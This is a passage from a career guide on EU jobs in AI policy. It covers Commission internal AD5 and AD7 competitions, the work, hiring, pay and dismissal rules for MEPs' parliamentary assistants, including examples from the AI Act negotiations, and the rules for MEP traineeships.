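People who already work for the Commission can also get a permanent post through internal competitions. In 2026 the Commission opened two general internal competitions for administrators, each with 100 places. The AD7 competition was open to officials and eligible temporary agents, according to *2026 COM Internal Competition AD7* (Revy, 2026). The AD5 competition, COM/AD5/108/2026, closed on 30 June.

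Candidates for the Commission's internal AD5 competition needed a three-year degree, the Commission's own certification programme, or professional training equivalent to a degree, according to EU Training's *2026 COM Internal Competition AD5 applications open* (2026). Their second language had to be English, French or German. Contract agents may want to check the conditions of each notice before counting on this route, since working at the Commission does not always make them eligible.

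The first test differs from the one in the open competition. EU Training's *2026 COM Internal Competition AD5 Administrators Webcast* (2026) describes an adaptive test of numerical, inductive and deductive reasoning, with 24 questions in 36 minutes. Candidates must score at or above the 60th percentile of a comparison group. EU Training's *What's coming up in July 2026* (2026) gives a tentative timetable, with oral tests in December 2026 or January 2027 for those who pass the earlier stages. There are only a hundred places, but the competition is limited to Commission staff, so the odds are very likely better than 1 in 117.

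### Could EPSO disappear?

On 29 September 2026, Politico reported in *The EU weighs axing its exam board* that the EU was considering abolishing EPSO. Nothing has changed for candidates so far, and EPSO went ahead with the reasoning tests six weeks later. Even if the EU closed the office, it would probably still need competitions to appoint officials, as it did before EPSO existed. The bigger risk for future applicants is another long gap between competitions while the institutions work out a new system.

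### How advisers rate the route

In February 2026, advisers concerned with AI safety urged their readers to enter the graduate competition. Like others at the time, they expected much better odds than it turned out to offer. A success rate of 5% would have meant that one in 20 candidates succeeded, and a rate of 3% about one in 33.

The advice to apply was still reasonable, because the form took little time, required no experience, and kept open a chance at a permanent job that might not come again for years. But it would be a mistake to turn down a good contract or an MEP's offer to wait for the result. Even someone with five times the average chance would have only about a 4% chance of making the list, and about a 2% chance of getting a job if half of those on the list find one.

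A candidate who did very well in verbal reasoning in November has good reason to spend weeks on EU knowledge before the second part, and much of what they learn will be useful in any Brussels job. A candidate who barely passed has already lost up to 20 of the 100 points in the preliminary score and would probably do better to spend the time applying elsewhere.

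## How does one become an assistant to an MEP, and what does the job give?

MEPs choose their own accredited parliamentary assistants (APAs) without a competition or central test, and the Parliament employs them. At the end of 2024, 2,024 people held assistants' contracts, for 720 MEPs, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), a resolution on the Parliament's own spending. A recent graduate who finds the right office may be drafting amendments to an AI law within months, but can lose the job at short notice if the MEP resigns or no longer trusts them.

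### Who works for an MEP

Accredited assistants work on the Parliament's premises, usually in Brussels, and often travel to Strasbourg for the monthly plenary sessions. MEPs employ local assistants directly, under national law, in the country that elected them. Local assistants mostly deal with voters and events at home, so their jobs are of little use for AI policy. MEPs can share an accredited assistant, as five Swedish Social Democrats do.

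The political groups, in which MEPs from like-minded parties sit together, hire their own advisers. A group adviser usually follows one committee for all the group's members, so may work on AI laws more steadily than an assistant whose MEP has many interests. These posts tend to suit people who already know the Parliament.

### What an assistant does on a file

*AI policy careers in the EU* divides assistants' jobs into two broad types: administration and press, and legislation and policy. Lawyers and economists hold most of the policy jobs. In a small office one person may do some of each, so candidates should ask how the office divides the work.

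When the Commission proposes a law, a committee of the Parliament takes charge and appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the committee's position and later leads the negotiations. Each of the other political groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate for it. For a policy assistant in one of these offices, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant reads the proposal, meets companies, campaigners and researchers who want to change it, and advises the MEP on what to support.
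2. The assistant drafts amendments, which the MEP approves and submits.
3. Assistants and group advisers from the negotiating offices meet to merge rival amendments into compromises that can win a majority. They leave the disputes they can't settle to the MEPs.
4. Once the Parliament has a position, it negotiates with the Council and the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The assistant briefs the MEP on where to give way, and works through the less political parts of the text in technical meetings beforehand.

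Kai Zenner did this work on the AI Act as head of office and digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, the German MEP. Voss wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion on the Act. He was also shadow rapporteur for the centre-right European People's Party in the civil liberties committee, one of the two committees in charge. MEPs submitted more than 3,000 amendments, far more than they could discuss themselves.

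One dispute was over what counts as AI. The Commission had proposed a definition tied to a list of techniques, while Voss's group preferred the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The final definition is close to the OECD's. Many offices and governments helped shape it, so it would be wrong to credit one assistant, but assistants spend their days on the wording of such definitions. The assistants of the two lead rapporteurs, Laura Caroli for Brando Benifei and Dan Nechita for Dragoș Tudorache, had even more influence, because they negotiated on behalf of the whole Parliament.

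### Why the committee matters so much

Zenner, Caroli and Nechita all worked for MEPs with a formal role on the Act. An ordinary member of the committee can submit amendments, but their assistant won't normally be in the room when the negotiators settle the text. An assistant whose MEP sits on the fisheries and agriculture committees may do little work on AI, even if both are interested in it.

The relevant committees are internal market, civil liberties, legal affairs and industry. Even there, nobody can promise an applicant work on a particular law, because the political groups share out rapporteurships only when a proposal arrives. Timing also matters because some laws move quickly. The AI Act took more than two and a half years to get from proposal to political deal, but the Digital Omnibus on AI took about six months. An assistant who started halfway through the omnibus would have missed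 most of the drafting.

When no law is being negotiated, assistants can help their MEP question the Commission about how it enforces the AI Act. These questions are a weak tool when the Commission is slow to answer. The European Parliament complained that the longest wait for a written reply in 2024 was 475 days.

Before applying, candidates should look up the MEP's committees and past reports on the Parliament's website. An MEP who has been a rapporteur or shadow rapporteur on a digital law is a better choice than one who only gives speeches about AI.

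### How offices hire

The legal requirements are modest. Under the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants (2026 version, EUR-Lex), an assistant normally needs EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The minimum education is a post-secondary diploma, or a secondary-school diploma and three years of relevant experience. The conditions explicitly let MEPs choose assistants on political affinity, which an EPSO competition would not allow.

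Some offices advertise vacancies on their own websites, on social media or through their national party. Others hire a former trainee or someone a colleague recommended, so a job may be gone before outsiders hear of it. Language also limits an applicant's options, since an MEP who has to answer voters and journalists in Danish will usually want at least one assistant who can write good Danish. Applicants should therefore start with MEPs from their own country whose party they could honestly work for.

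Writing to an MEP who has not advertised a post is normal. Maynooth University's *Tips on Applying to be a Parliamentary Assistant*, an older guide, recommends addressing the MEP by name and referring to their committees and recent work. It says applicants need not be party members but should at least support the party's policies, and it warns them to expect many rejections. For an AI job, a one-page note on a current legislative file, with a proposed amendment, would probably show more about an applicant than a general letter about the importance of AI.

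There seem to be no public statistics on applicants, and they would be hard to compile because each office collects its own applications. The number of posts gives only a rough idea of the odds. MEPs have fewer than three accredited assistants each on average, and only a minority of MEPs work on digital laws, so the posts with real AI content at any one time probably number in the dozens. A candidate who speaks the right language, belongs to the right party and knows the AI Act may have few serious rivals for one of these posts, while someone without party or language ties may have no realistic chance at most offices.

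### When to apply

Most hiring happens just after a European election, when new MEPs need staff and existing assistants' contracts have run out. In 2024 the Parliament recruited 1,339 accredited assistants by its opening session in July, about five weeks after the vote. About 800 left that year. Many of the 1,339 had probably worked for an MEP before, but there must still have been hundreds of openings for newcomers. Maynooth University advises applying shortly before the election or right after it, and judging by the 2024 figures, waiting until September would be a mistake. The next election is in 2029.

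Some posts may open much sooner. The Parliament elects its president, vice-presidents and committee chairs for two and a half years, so the next vote is due in early 2027. MEPs can change committees at the same time. Vice-presidents and quaestors (the MEPs who look after members' administrative affairs) get extra assistants, whom the Parliament employs as temporary agents. If they recruit these assistants from other MEPs' offices, those offices will have posts to fill. There is less turnover than after an election, but it is a good time to contact MEPs who have just joined a relevant committee.

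Vacancies also come up at other times, because assistants leave and MEPs resign. Someone who starts in early 2027 can expect at most about two and a half years before the term ends.

### A traineeship with an MEP

Many people first enter an MEP's office as trainees. Each MEP chooses their own trainees, and there is no fixed application period. These traineeships are separate from the Schuman traineeship, which the Parliament's administration runs.

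A traineeship lasts from six weeks to five months, according to a European Parliament leaflet for new trainees. The MEP can ask to extend it once, by up to four months. The trainee can spend the extension with a different MEP if both agree, but there can be no gap between the two periods. The MEP sets the allowance, between €1,000 and €1,638 a month for full-time work at January 2025 rates, and can add €300 for travel. Typical tasks include research and handling the MEP's diary, phone calls, social media and visitors. *AI policy careers in the EU* found that trainees often also work on research projects or write amendments, but that this varies by office.

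The rules on who can apply are in the European Parliament's *Traineeships and study visits with Members*, a flyer from 2024. Applicants must:

- be at least 18 and have finished secondary school at university-entrance level
- have a thorough knowledge of one official EU language
- have no employment contract during the traineeship
- never have been an MEP's trainee or accredited assistant before

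Citizens of EU and candidate countries can apply, and MEPs may take others who meet the host country's visa and work rules.

Under the last condition, a person can do only one such traineeship, and only before becoming an assistant. A short placement in an office with no interest in AI uses up that chance, unless another MEP agrees to take over the extension. Spending more than six weeks in an MEP's office also rules out a later Blue Book traineeship.

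A study visit lets someone try out an office first. It lasts up to six weeks, is normally unpaid, and does not prevent them from becoming an MEP's trainee later.

A traineeship can lead to an assistant's job because the MEP already knows the trainee's work, but nobody seems to have published how often this happens. Each MEP can host up to three trainees and study visitors at once. That allows up to 2,160 across the Parliament, more than the total number of accredited assistants, so most trainees cannot expect to stay.

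### Pay

There are 19 grades, and the MEP indicates which one the assistant gets. The Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025) gives the basic monthly salaries that have applied since 1 July 2025:

| Grade | Basic salary | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,377 | Lowest grade |
| 5 | €3,530 | |
| 8 | €4,499 | Close to the lowest salary for contract agents in administrative and advisory jobs (€4,449) |
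| 12 | €6,217 | Close to the starting salary of an AD5 official (€6,153) |
| 14 | €7,308 | Lowest grade that requires a degree or equivalent experience |
| 19 | €10,949 | Highest grade |

These amounts are for full-time work, before deductions. Assistants who qualify for the expatriation allowance get at least another €514 a month. *US Flash July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the staff union Union Syndicale, forecast a salary increase of more than 3% at the end of 2026, backdated to 1 July. At grade 8, a 3% increase would add about €135 a month.

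There seems to be no public breakdown of assistants by grade. One assistant, whose court case is in the judgments database BAILII, started at grade 5 in March 2015 and moved to grade 6 ten months later, but that is weak evidence of what offices pay now.

Assistants' salaries come out of the MEP's monthly staff allowance, according to a Parliament decision on EUR-Lex, so an MEP cannot put everyone on a high grade. A later decision on EUR-Lex set out increases that should have brought the allowance to about €31,100 by April 2025. Basic salaries for four assistants on grade 12 would use up 80% of that, and the MEP may also have local staff to pay. An applicant with a good offer elsewhere can try to negotiate the grade, but should do so before signing.

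The MEP also sets the working hours, normally up to 42 a week. Overtime is unpaid.

### How the job can end

All contracts are fixed-term and normally end no later than the parliamentary term. An assistant whose MEP wins another term still needs a new contract.

If an assistant works for only one MEP and that MEP leaves early, the job ends at the end of the same month. The assistant then gets a third of their basic salary for each month left on the contract, up to three months' salary. At grade 8, that comes to about €9,000 with six months left and €13,500 with nine months or more. In April 2026, the European Parliament asked its administration to look into a notice period for such cases. Assistants shared by several MEPs are safer because the end-of-month rule does not apply to them.

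The MEP can also ask the Parliament to end the contract early because trust has broken down. Notice is one month per year of service, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three. Either side can first ask for conciliation. Serious misconduct can lead to dismissal without notice, but only after the assistant has had a chance to respond.

A dismissal over trust is hard to fight. The Parliament terminated one assistant's contract in January 2023, and he took the case to the EU's General Court, which rejected it more than three years after the dismissal and ordered him to pay the costs (Official Journal of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court of 3 June 2026* (2026)). But the Parliament lost a different case, described in Agence Europe's *General Court of European Union rules against Parliament*, in which the court found that it had failed to protect a whistleblowing assistant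 from possible reprisals.

Former assistants can claim a monthly unemployment allowance of between €1,248 and €2,937, minus any national benefits, if they served at least six months, did not resign, live in an EU country and register as jobseekers. Those dismissed for disciplinary reasons do not qualify.

### Where assistants go next

Building a long career as an assistant is difficult. *AI policy careers in the EU* found few good opportunities for advancement inside the Parliament after an adviser's post in an MEP's office. Assistants currently cannot enter the Parliament's internal competitions, so those who want a permanent post have to enter an open one. In April 2026, the Parliament asked its leadership to explore letting assistants into the internal competitions.

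There seem to be no statistics on where assistants go next. Among the AI Act's negotiators, Caroli joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Nechita became EU director of the Transatlantic Policy Network, which brings together politicians and companies from both sides of the Atlantic. The AI Act is the most famous AI law in the world, so an assistant with two years on less prominent files is unlikely to get the same offers.

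Lobbying firms, companies and campaign groups also value people who know how the Parliament negotiates. Assistants could also stand for election themselves. One commenter on *AI policy careers in the EU* argued that the first MEP known for expertise in AI safety would have outsized influence, since colleagues tend to follow whoever knows an uncontroversial subject best. This was more plausible in 2019, before AI became a major political issue.

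### How advisers rate the route

Advisers concerned with AI mostly recommend these jobs, but only briefly. *AI policy careers in the EU* (2019) gave the most detailed view. It described a policy post as promising if the MEP was interested in the right areas, and reported, from anecdotal evidence, that many policy assistants got their jobs less than four years after graduating. Many of its interviewees thought the Council had more influence in practice than the Parliament, though some disagreed.

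*Resources & opportunities for careers in European AI Policy* (2023) listed junior assistant posts for early-career people and senior ones for mid-career people, both after the 2024 elections. It also said US policy work would probably be more impactful for many people. In February 2024, *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)* said in a single line that readers could work for an MEP who deals with AI, but urged them to plan to join the AI Office.

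That order made sense just before the AI Office began hiring, and it still does for enforcement work. But an MEP's office has a say in whether the law changes, as it did in the 2026 omnibus, and a junior assistant can get closer to those negotiations than most junior staff elsewhere. The advisers' case is weaker for an MEP without a role on digital laws. An assistant in the wrong office may spend years on other subjects and leave associated with a party, whereas a Blue Book trainee in a dull unit loses five months.

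An assistant's party label matters less for some careers than others. Former assistants can work for think tanks and companies with many different political leanings, but an MEP from a rival party is unlikely to hire them. People who want to keep AI safety out of party politics may also find the job uncomfortable, because an assistant has to support the MEP's line even when another group has the better amendment.
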